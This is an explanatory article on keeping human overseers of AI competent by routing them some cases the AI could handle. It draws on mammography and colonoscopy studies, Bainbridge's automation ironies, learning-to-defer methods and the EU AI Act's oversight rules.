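# Routing work to humans on purpose to keep overseers competent

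## Why an overseer's skill depends on the work the AI takes over

Practice routing means sending people cases that an AI system could have handled, so that they keep a skill they would otherwise lose. It matters wherever people and an AI share a stream of work and someone acts as overseer. An overseer checks the AI's output, decides the cases it hands over, or takes over when it fails. A deferral rule determines whether the AI or a person handles each case. The usual rule gives people only the cases they are expected to handle better than the AI. As the AI improves, there are fewer of those cases, so overseers get less practice at the work they oversee.

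Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) ran a breast-screening trial in Córdoba, Spain, on the mammograms of 31,301 women. In the standard arrangement, two radiologists read every exam. In the one being tested, an AI first gave each exam a risk score from one to ten. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), exams scoring seven or less counted as normal without a radiologist looking at them, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's support. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the AI cleared 19,917 exams and sent 11,384 to radiologists, which cut the number of readings from 62,602 to 22,768.

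The mix of exams changes too. Standard reading found 198 cancers, about one in every 158 exams. The AI approach found more, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, and radiologists read only about a third as many exams, so at least one in every 58 exams they read showed a cancer. Radiologists therefore see fewer ordinary healthy breasts. That may matter, since they judge what looks wrong against their sense of what normal looks like. The trial can't show whether it does, because both approaches ran in parallel on the same women, so someone in Córdoba was still reading every exam.

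Some programmes already use AI in routine screening. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* lists clinics in the United States and Hungary as well as the Danish Capital Region, where the reading workload fell by 33.5%. Suppose a department used Córdoba's approach for five years, and then the AI broke down or someone suspected it was clearing exams that showed cancer. Its radiologists would have to go back to reading every exam, about 2.7 times their recent load, and most would be of a kind they had stopped seeing. Should the deferral rule have sent them some of the cleared exams during those five years?

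### Bainbridge's argument

The worry is much older than current AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, worked it out for process plants and flight decks, where operators watched automatic controls and stepped in when these failed. Her reasoning comes down to five claims:

1. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching the system and taking over from it.
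2. Operators keep the skill for taking over by running the plant on ordinary days.
3. Automation removes the ordinary days, so the skill fades.
4. A failure demands more skill than an ordinary day does.
5. So the more reliable the automation, the less ready the operator is when it fails.

Skill fades most visibly in manual control. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level with few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly at the target. A novice overshoots, and the output oscillates around it. The experienced operator is better at judging the size and timing of each adjustment, but this judgement deteriorates without use. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may therefore perform like a novice again, and be unable to tell easily whether a swinging dial is due to a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction a moment earlier.

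Knowledge fades as well. People easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge's contrasting example is a school subject that someone once passed an exam in and has ignored since. Operators also learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens, so they retain little from classroom teaching alone. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

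When a person has to take over from automation, something has probably gone wrong already, and the plant needs unusual actions to control it. That person should therefore be more skilled than average and less busy. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's point about hand control hardly applies to a radiologist, if at all, but her point about knowledge seems to. She gave no figures for how fast skills decline, and the evidence from AI-assisted work, such as the findings on doctors doing colonoscopies, is recent. Her conclusion also assumes that a person could help during a failure. Where stopping the process is simple and cheap, she recommended that it stop automatically. Where a fault unfolds within seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, she thought only an automatic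 response would do. That leaves failures that are slow enough for a person to help with and too serious to leave alone. Screening loosely fits that description, since a mammogram can wait some days for a reader, though not many months.

Her first remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a little of every shift. If that idea seemed "laughable", she added, they would need practice on a simulator instead. At one plant she knew of, operators were already switching the process to manual without permission on night shifts when no managers were present.

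Bainbridge also took up other engineers' criticism of the "Fitts list", the practice of giving people and machines the tasks each does best. The criticism is that this practice doesn't account for how people will keep their skills once the work is divided. A deferral rule that gives every case to the better performer applies the same practice case by case.

### The proposal to accept some inefficiency

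Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind extend the argument to AI agents in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). Most of the paper is about how agents and people should delegate tasks to one another, and one short section covers the loss of human skill. They expect this loss to be especially likely where there is a systematic bias in which tasks go to people. A rule that seeks the best answer on every case produces such a bias. They propose that the system occasionally introduce "minor inefficiencies" by giving people tasks it would not otherwise have given them, specifically to maintain their skill. Otherwise, they fear, people will be able to delegate work but unable to judge the results.

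In the Córdoba workflow, sending one in twenty of the cleared exams back to radiologists would add about 1,000 exams. With two readers each, that is about 2,000 readings on top of 22,768, or 9% more work. Because nearly all of those exams would be normal, they would help radiologists regain familiarity with healthy tissue but do much less for their ability to spot a cancer the AI had missed.

Tomašev and colleagues offer no such figures, no experiment and no method for picking the tasks, and they hedge the idea with a "perhaps". They suggest that experts could be required to give a detailed rationale with each judgement, or a pre-mortem (an account of how it might turn out wrong), to keep them thinking. For junior staff, who have no skill yet to maintain, they say the system should track each person's progress and choose tasks at the edge of their ability. The AI would supply templates at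 first and withdraw them as the junior improves. Tomašev and colleagues think watching an AI work is too passive to teach anyone the job.

In the same paper, Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who are asked to verify too many steps will start approving without looking. A practice case therefore has to be real work that the person does unaided, because another approval request would take up their time and give them very little practice.

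### What each kind of overseer has to be able to do

How much practice overseers need, and what kind, depends on their job. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three increasingly demanding ways oversight can work, which are handover, error detection and synergy. They use "handover" both for taking a case that the AI passes on because it has reached the limit of its competence and for taking over after a breakdown. These two kinds of handover require rather different skills, so it helps to treat them separately.

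Someone who checks an AI's answers needs a good idea of what a right answer looks like and some knowledge of where that particular AI makes mistakes. In one example from Gaube and colleagues, a tool flags bleeding on head CT scans and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. That radiologist could go a long time without reading a scan before seeing the AI's diagnosis. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* raises the same worry about a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writes none. The lawyer may become less able to notice a strategic omission, which is hard to spot because the problem is something missing from the page. Checkers can also do damage by overruling right answers, so synergy, the most demanding standard, requires them to leave the AI alone when it is working well as well as correct it when it is mistaken. A scheme that tests people only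 on doing the task will not show whether doing it maintains their skill at checking it.

Overseers who decide the cases an AI hands over need full skill on hard cases, and the work itself gives them some practice. Radiologists in the Córdoba workflow would still read 11,384 exams, including every cancer the programme detects. But their experience would narrow, and they could lose skill with the kinds of exams they no longer read.

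A person who takes over when the AI fails must handle the whole range of the task, including the easy cases, at full volume and often at short notice. They also need what Gaube and colleagues call situational awareness, an up-to-date grasp of what is going on. Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly here, because a person whose only duty is to stand by gets no practice from the job.

### Other reasons why oversight fails

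An overseer can miss errors without having lost any skill. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer or the absence of an alert without enough checking, causes the same misses in people who can do the work. Parasuraman and Riley, two human-factors researchers, classed this kind of overreliance as "misuse" of automation and linked it to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies with error rates of around 55% in scenarios where the information needed to catch the problem was available, and it is not obvious that more flying practice would reduce such errors.

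Fatigue is a separate problem. Bainbridge drew on vigilance research to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Too many alarms also dull attention. She advised against relieving the boredom by making the computer fail more often, because operators would then stop trusting it.

A skilled, alert person may still have lost track of the current situation. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who comes in only when an alarm sounds hasn't had that time. Missing this preparation matters a great deal in a plant or an aircraft, but little for a radiologist opening a new scan. Some overseers never learned the skill, because the AI was already doing the simple work their seniors had trained on.

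Some simple comparisons help to tell these apart:

| Cause | What would show it | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Skill decay | Rested and unhurried, the person does worse without the AI than they once did | Regular unaided work, on live cases or a simulator |
| Automation bias | The person gets a case right alone and wrong with a mistaken AI answer on the screen | Having the person answer before seeing the AI's answer |
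| Fatigue | Misses rise over a shift, or with the number of alerts | Shorter spells of watching, fewer and better alarms |
| Losing track of the situation | The person decides well after time to catch up and badly at once | Better displays, briefings, a slower handover |
| Never having learned | The person has no record of ever doing the task well unaided | Graded training with feedback |

The causes can overlap. A radiologist who no longer trusts their own reading has a fairly good reason to accept the machine's, so skill decay may first appear as automation bias. But an organisation that skips the comparisons can easily choose the wrong remedy. Practice routing treats skill decay, and a larger, more carefully graded version could train beginners. For a team already worn out by alerts, adding cases to the normal load would probably make things worse.

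### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes competent oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical devices and AI used in hiring, credit and policing. *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that put a system on the market, to design it so that overseers can understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them support.

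Neither article applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed both in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The National Law Review counts medical devices among these products, so a mammography AI would normally get the later date. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from both articles until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also softened a duty already in force, so employers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure it.

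Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly requires that overseers' competence be maintained. Article 26 can be read as implying a continuing duty, since an overseer who has lost the skill no longer has "the necessary competence". But it sets no test, interval or minimum amount of unaided work, whereas the rules for airline pilots and reactor operators require recurring practice, and it leaves deployers free to organise oversight as they see fit. Article 14 mentions automation bias but not skill decay. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that even for automation bias, the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes. The Commission is due to issue guidelines on applying both articles, which could specify what deployers must do to keep overseers competent over time.

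## How a deferral rule decides which cases people get

Córdoba's deferral rule was a cut-off on the AI's risk score. A radiologist's likely accuracy on an exam did not affect the decision. Most research on deferral since 2018 has tried to take the human's likely accuracy into account as well.

### From declining a case to choosing who answers it

The cut-off goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 worked out when a character-reading machine should reject a character instead of identifying it. The machine computes a probability for each possible letter and rejects the character if the highest probability is below the cut-off. The cut-off depends on how much worse a mistake is than a rejection. The calculation doesn't cover what happens to the rejected characters.

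The person who handles the cases a model rejects is better at some than at others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) took this into account and started the branch of machine learning known as learning to defer. According to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), it showed that allowing for an expert's particular strengths and biases can make the whole system more accurate and fairer than a fixed rejection rule does. Suppose a model is 70% sure of an answer. Chow's rule might reject the case, which would be a mistake if the only person available gets such cases right 60% of the time. A model that is 90% sure should still defer to someone who gets 98% of such cases right.

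In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) introduced a training method and proved that it optimizes for the best division of work between the model and the expert. Most later methods build on their formulation.

### The loss and the rule that minimises it

A learning-to-defer system has two parts. A classifier h gives an answer h(x) to each case x. A rejector r decides whose answer counts, with r(x) = 0 for the classifier's and r(x) = 1 for the person's. Write y for the right answer and m for the person's answer, and let I(…) equal 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. The quantity to minimise is

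L(h, r) = average over cases of { (1 − r(x)) × I(h(x) ≠ y) + r(x) × I(m ≠ y) }

For any one case, r switches one of the two terms off, so L is simply the share of cases that the person and the AI together get wrong. The best classifier gives the most probable answer. The best rejector follows this rule:

defer x to the person if P(m = y | x) ≥ the highest P(y = k | x) over all answers k

In words, the person gets the case when their chance of being right is at least as high as the model's.

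The size of the difference in accuracy doesn't matter. If the AI is right 95% of the time on some class of cases, a person who is right 94% of the time gets none of them, just like a person who is right 60% of the time. Many versions also add a penalty for asking the person, who then has to be more accurate than the AI by at least that much. With a penalty of two percentage points, even a person who is right 96% of the time gets none of these cases.

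The rule also treats each case in isolation. It takes the person's chance of being right as an input, but L has no term for how answering or skipping this case affects that chance later.

Nobody can minimise L directly with the usual methods. Each answer is either right or wrong, so a tiny change to a network's weights usually leaves L exactly where it was, and a training method that works by small improvements has no slope to follow. A surrogate loss is a smooth substitute that leads to the same rule. Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. With three possible diagnoses, the network produces four scores and converts them into shares that add up to 100%. The loss on each training case is

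−log(share of the right answer) − I(m = y) × log(share of "defer")

Training therefore always pushes up the share of the right diagnosis, and pushes up "defer" as well whenever the person got that case right.

For example, a type of skin spot might be a harmless mole 70% of the time, a melanoma 20% and something else 10%, and a dermatologist might diagnose such spots correctly 80% of the time. Averaged over many of these spots, the surrogate is lowest when the shares for the three diagnoses and "defer" are in the ratio 70 : 20 : 10 : 80, or about 39%, 11%, 6% and 44%. "Defer" has the largest share, so the dermatologist gets the case. If the dermatologist were right only 60% of the time, "harmless mole" would have 44% and "defer" 38%, so the network would answer. Both outcomes match the optimal rule.

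That match holds with unlimited data and a flexible enough network. Real systems have neither, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) describe later work that found the early surrogates can miss a perfect division of work even when the chosen type of model could represent one. Their own surrogates fix this for systems with several experts. Such advances get closer to the minimum of L but don't change L.

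The training data matter more for practice. Training the surrogate requires the person's own answer to each case, so the system learns how skilled they were when they gave those answers. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (April 2026) lists changes in expert behaviour among the things that would need a different model.

### An experiment on dividing the work

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested how to split fact-checking between an AI and people recruited online. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. The researchers adjusted its probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true. In August 2026, they extended the analysis to newer AI.

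In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability that each was true. They got 73.5% right, almost the same as the AI alone at 73.3%. When the AI's probability was 50%, no better than chance, people got about 62% right. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying the AI. They put too much trust in what they had found out themselves. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when its probability was 50%.

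The best policy on these figures was to let the AI decide alone outside the 33–69% range and to give people the rest. The second stage tried it on new participants against four alternatives:

| Who decides | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| AI decides the confident cases, people the rest, seeing the AI's probability | 74.9% |
| AI decides the confident cases, people the rest, without seeing it | 74.7% |
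| People decide everything, seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, seeing only a low, middle or high rating | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |

Automating the confident cases worked, and it also removed much of the human work. Averaged over all statements, the time people spent fell from 44.6 seconds per statement to about 20.

In the second row, hiding the AI's probability on the cases that people decided lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. An organisation in this position could have people do their share of the work unaided with almost no loss of accuracy, but they would still practise only on the cases where the AI is unsure.

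Agarwal and colleagues then recalculated the best policy for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which gets 86.4% of statements right on its own. The share of statements going to people falls from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain from involving people at all from 2.3 points to 0.4. Even that gain may be overstated, because 12 of the 20 apparent Sol errors they checked came from a wrong or ambiguous answer key.

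The new figures combine the newer model's output with people's accuracy at judging statements in 2024. Treating that accuracy as fixed is reasonable for amateurs who take part once, but people on a professional team may become less accurate after several years of handling 14% of the cases instead of all of them.

### Rules that follow a person's accuracy through the day

Some recent methods let human accuracy vary, mainly to account for fatigue. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly called healthy) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A rule trained on their average accuracy would send them too few cases early in the morning and too many later.

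FALCON, which Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues present in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), counts the cases a person has handled in the current session. The person's accuracy depends on that count, rising during a short warm-up and then falling along an S-shaped curve, in one example from 90% up to 100% and eventually down to 70%. Because each choice of who takes a case affects how tired the person will be later, the system learns over whole sessions of 100 or 200 images, using reinforcement learning with a reward for every right answer. The designer can also set lower and upper limits on the person's share of the work. Training enforces them with penalties that grow for as long as the share is outside the limits.

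Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four image collections, using simulated people. Their score averages accuracy over every possible split of the work, from all-human to all-AI. FALCON scored 74.0 on a standard set of everyday photographs, against 71.0 for the best earlier method, and led by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the other three collections. Its lead on the photographs grew to about five points when the simulated people tired quickly. The lead was under one point when they stayed accurate and every method had trained on that pattern. One test used a fatigue curve from real radiologists, who recalled 78% of cases correctly at first and 66% after 100 readings.

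Mou and colleagues' optimal rule depends on time. It gives the person case x at moment t if the person's chance of being right at that moment is at least the model's. One version of their system learns a separate deferral rule for each position in a sequence of cases. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries forward information from earlier cases, including whether the person's last checked answer was right.

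The first test used the accuracy curves of three real people who had labelled small photographs. Compared with a rule that ignored time, the recurrent version raised the system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% for the person whose accuracy dropped most sharply, and by 2.2 and 0.9 points for the other two. Replaying those people's actual answers gave similar gains, though with 200 answers each the smallest gain could have been chance. On chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week, the average score for ranking sick patients above healthy ones rose from 0.792 to 0.836. The researchers exaggerated the tiredness to make the methods easier to tell apart, so that gain is probably larger than a hospital would see.

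### Why these rules do not preserve skill

Both methods send fewer cases to a person who performs worse. This helps a tired person, who recovers by resting. But someone who is losing skill because they get too little work needs more cases, and a rule built for fatigue would give them even fewer. A record of right and wrong answers looks much the same in both situations.

FALCON already models a person whose state changes with the work they get, and it includes a minimum share of cases for humans. But after the warm-up, more work only lowers accuracy. The count of work resets to zero at the start of each session to represent a night's sleep, so work in one session doesn't affect the person in later ones.

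In a test on classifying abusive tweets, Mou and colleagues include a simulated person who improves along a practice curve. This person improves with every tweet, including those the AI handles, so the system has no reason to send them a case for practice.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), which presents another recent method, explicitly states the underlying assumption that querying an expert doesn't change how experts answer, "as when a forecast does not affect the weather". That is sensible for the paper's example of competing weather models, but not for a radiologist, whose skill can change over five years depending on which cases they get.

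The closest thing to a deferral rule that accounts for practice is the decision model in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026). A worker has either high or low skill and meets three kinds of task: training tasks, which build skill, repetitive tasks, which build little, and novel tasks, which only a highly skilled person can do well. The worker either does each task or hands it to the AI, and the choice affects their skill next time. A low-skilled worker earns 10 points for doing a training task and 15 for handing it over. Doing it is still the better choice, because it brings a 30% chance of becoming highly skilled, and a highly skilled worker earns 100 points on a novel task. Repetitive tasks usually go to the AI.

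With these illustrative numbers, the case for training beginners is much stronger than the case for keeping experts in practice. A highly skilled worker who does a training task also gives up 5 points, but only cuts the risk of losing their skill from 5% to 1%. Since the difference in value between high and low skill is the same in both cases, the beginner's practice is worth 7.5 times as much. Assuming faster skill loss would change that ratio. Yang and colleagues used no human data, and their worker has only two skill levels, so their model can't yet be used to divide a hospital's work case by case.

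| Method | What changes the person's accuracy | What sending a case does to it | Lasting effect of past work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| FALCON, by Zhang and colleagues | Cases handled this session | Lowers it after a short warm-up | None, as each session starts afresh |
| Mou and colleagues | Position in a sequence of cases | Nothing | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Whether the person did the task or the AI did | Can raise it, or make a loss less likely | Yes |

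Economists have also begun to model the employer's side, as in *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), which builds on Bainbridge's argument. No deferral method trained on real cases appears to account for how people's skills improve when they are sent work and decline when they are not.

### A spiral, with invented numbers

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 cases of one kind each year. The AI would get 95% of them right, and the hospital's doctors would get 94% right. The optimal rule gives every case to the AI, which makes 500 errors a year where the doctors would have made 600.

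Without practice on these cases, the doctors' accuracy on them falls to 85%. The hospital's results don't change, because the doctors no longer handle these cases. If someone tested the doctors now and retrained the rule, the AI's lead would have grown from one point to ten, and the original decision would look better than it did when the hospital made it.

Then the inputs change, perhaps because the hospital buys a new scanner, and the AI's accuracy drops to 80%, or 2,000 errors a year. Assume that the new images don't affect the doctors' accuracy. At 85%, they make 1,500 errors instead of the 600 they would have made at their old standard. The lost skill adds 900 errors in one year, as many as the rule had prevented in nine years.

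Even that outcome requires the hospital to notice the AI's decline and to have enough doctors for 10,000 extra cases. A rule that still used the old estimates of 95% and 94% would leave every case with the AI. If the doctors had slipped to 78%, even a rule with accurate, current estimates would give every case to the AI, at 80%, and the doctors would get no work through which to recover their skill. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) proves that this kind of feedback loop can settle at either high or low skill, and that a better AI makes the low-skill outcome easier to fall into.

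The example depends heavily on the doctors' nine-point slip. If they had fallen only to 92%, the lost skill would cause 200 errors a year, or two years' savings. The example also depends on the change affecting the AI but not the doctors, which is plausible for a new scanner and less so for a new disease. Sending the doctors one case in ten from the beginning, to keep them in practice, would have added only ten errors a year. But none of the deferral methods can show whether that much practice would have kept them at 94%.

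### Sending cases to find out how good people are

A hospital can run the AI on every case at little cost, including the ones that go to doctors, but it gets a doctor's answer only when it asks for one. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies a language model that passes queries to busy experts, includes this limit in its setup. The right answer becomes known only for queries that go to an expert, and only once the expert has worked through the queue. If people stop getting a whole class of cases, the estimate of their accuracy on that class stops updating.

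An out-of-date estimate can be too high, as in the hospital example, where the hospital had a weaker backup than it thought. It can also be too low. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers cannot detect a person's recovery after a bad spell, and they suggest deferring occasionally just to get feedback. In their results, withholding all feedback lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points while people followed the pattern in the training data. Feedback helped more when someone's accuracy dropped in a way the training data had not included, and slow skill decay would be such a change.

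This is a second reason to send people cases the AI could have handled, and it holds even if a few extra cases don't maintain anyone's skill.

The simplest way to keep people in practice is to guarantee them a fixed share of the work. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, study teams of people and AI models in which each member must get a set fraction of the tasks. They note that this guarantee provides continuing feedback on every member. When the AI is better at every task, their optimal rule gives the person the tasks where the AI's lead is smallest. This limits the loss in performance, but it makes the person's skill look better than it is, because it leaves out the tasks where the person is furthest behind. To learn how doctors would cope if they had to take over all the work, a hospital needs to give them a random sample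 of the cases the AI now handles.

The sample has to be large enough to show a decline. On 20 cases, doctors at 94% accuracy would make about one error and doctors at 85% about three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 200 cases, they would make about 12 and 30. For the hospital, 200 cases are 2% of the year's total, and with a one-point gap they would add about two errors. But that sample measures the doctors as a group, and measuring ten doctors separately with the same precision would take 2,000 cases. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial solution. Its system adapts to a new expert from a small set of that person's answers. In principle, the same method could update the estimate for a familiar person whose skill has changed, though it would still need recent answers.

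Someone also has to know which answers were right. Montreuil and colleagues assume that the correct answer becomes known after every case. But in screening, a woman whose exam is cleared has no biopsy, so a missed cancer may not be found until much later. If a wrong human answer could do harm in the meantime, the hospital can use a parallel case, in which the AI and a doctor answer separately and the doctor doesn't see the AI's answer. The hospital can then act on the AI's answer, or get a third opinion if the two disagree, and still learn something about the doctor.

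The simplest warning sign is a class of cases that no person has answered unaided in the past six months. A log can show this without any test. Any figure for human accuracy in that class is then at least six months old, and the deferral rule relies on it every day.

Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and they want the records used only for the deferral decision. Taken literally, this restriction would stop a hospital from using them to decide which doctors need more practice. A hospital that wants to do that would have to agree on it with its staff before it starts collecting the records.

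## What is known about skill loss when AI does the routine work

The nine-point fall in the hospital example was invented, but researchers have measured how well people perform without AI after using it for a while, in colonoscopy, programming, school mathematics and a few other tasks. A poor result can mean that someone has lost a skill, never acquired it, or still has it but is making less effort. Someone who is only making less effort may not need more cases.

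### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000, and they averaged about 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres installed a tool that marks possible polyps on the screen in real time. For a separate trial, the tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

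Budzyń and colleagues compared the doctors' unaided exams in the three months before the tool arrived with their exams on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 exams at each centre after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. Their main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of exams in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or a cancer.

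The doctors' detection rate was 28.4% (226 of 795 exams) before the tool arrived and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

The fall was uneven. The rate for the five women doctors dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good spell to be followed by a more ordinary one. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind with the greatest risk of cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per exam. But the doctors found only about 50 of these before and 40 after, too few to rule out a real change.

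### Why the cause of the fall is uncertain

A detection rate depends on how many patients have an adenoma and how often doctors find one that is there. If 40% of patients had one before the tool arrived, a rate of 28.4% means the doctors found one in 71% of those patients. The later rate of 22.4% could mean that 40% of patients still had one but the doctors found it in only 56% of them, or that the doctors still found 71% but only 31.5% of the new patients had one. A before-and-after comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. Even if the doctors did get worse, it can't show whether they had lost skill or were looking less carefully.

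The mix of patients probably changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic exams rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients in the unaided group were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The records of more than a third of the patients gave no reason for the exam, so adjusting for the reason could only partly account for the change in patients.

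The extra work could also have made the doctors tired or hurried. The researchers didn't have data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which would have helped show whether it did.

With the tool on, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the same doctors had achieved without it. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors' own performance had declined, and suggest that such tools may look good in trials partly because the doctors in the comparison group have got worse. A change in patients would produce the same pattern, since it would lower the rate with and without AI.

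Lack of practice is a poor explanation for the decline, because the doctors were still doing plenty of unaided exams. They did 648 in the later period, 47% of the total, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Their unaided work may have fallen further, because the count leaves out screening exams. If the tool did cause the decline, a change in habits or effort seems more likely than forgetting. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when the AI is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using a polyp detector, and another in which people reading mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected computer support.

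This result raises a problem for practice routing. The doctors handled nearly half of all cases without AI, probably more than a hospital would send them for practice, and their detection rate still fell. If the cause was a habit of waiting for the AI's marks, more unaided cases may not help unless something also makes the doctors search properly.

In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed the evidence on AI and doctors' diagnostic performance and cited only this study as evidence of a loss of unaided skill after routine AI use. Sánchez was the only person selecting studies and did not aim for a complete list, so there may be other studies of such a loss.

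### Later studies of colonoscopy

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with an AI polyp detector, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 exams in each phase. Before the trial, seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more. The researchers counted the exams in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

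| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement only among the less experienced doctors, and only while they were using the AI. They found no lasting gain or loss in either group.

That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes both a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their last-phase exams came an average of 17 months after their first-phase exams, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer exams in the last phase.

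The Norwegian result is also compatible with a real decline in Poland. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the tool is gone. A dip lasting a few weeks would largely disappear in an average over the whole last phase, but those weeks would matter a lot to a hospital whose AI had just broken down. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the tool than without it. They may never have relied on it much, so removing it may have had little effect on them.

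Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". But over three years, doctors may also improve for other reasons, which could mask a loss of skill.

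For trainees, the colonoscopy evidence points towards a benefit from training with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors trained with an AI polyp detector to three trained without one. Training required at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In each doctor's first 1,000 exams without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of exams and the others in 30.3%. For sessile lesions, which are flatter and easier to miss, the figures were 12.5% and 7.1%.

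The six thousand exams came from only three doctors in each group. The study used existing records and did not assign trainees at random, so one or two naturally careful doctors in the AI group could account for much of the gap. Still, the tool could plausibly teach, because it marks something on the screen and the trainee then has to look at it and decide what it is. Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts taught the trainees to inspect the bowel more thoroughly.

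### Learning a skill with AI

Programmers can hand over much more of the task to AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

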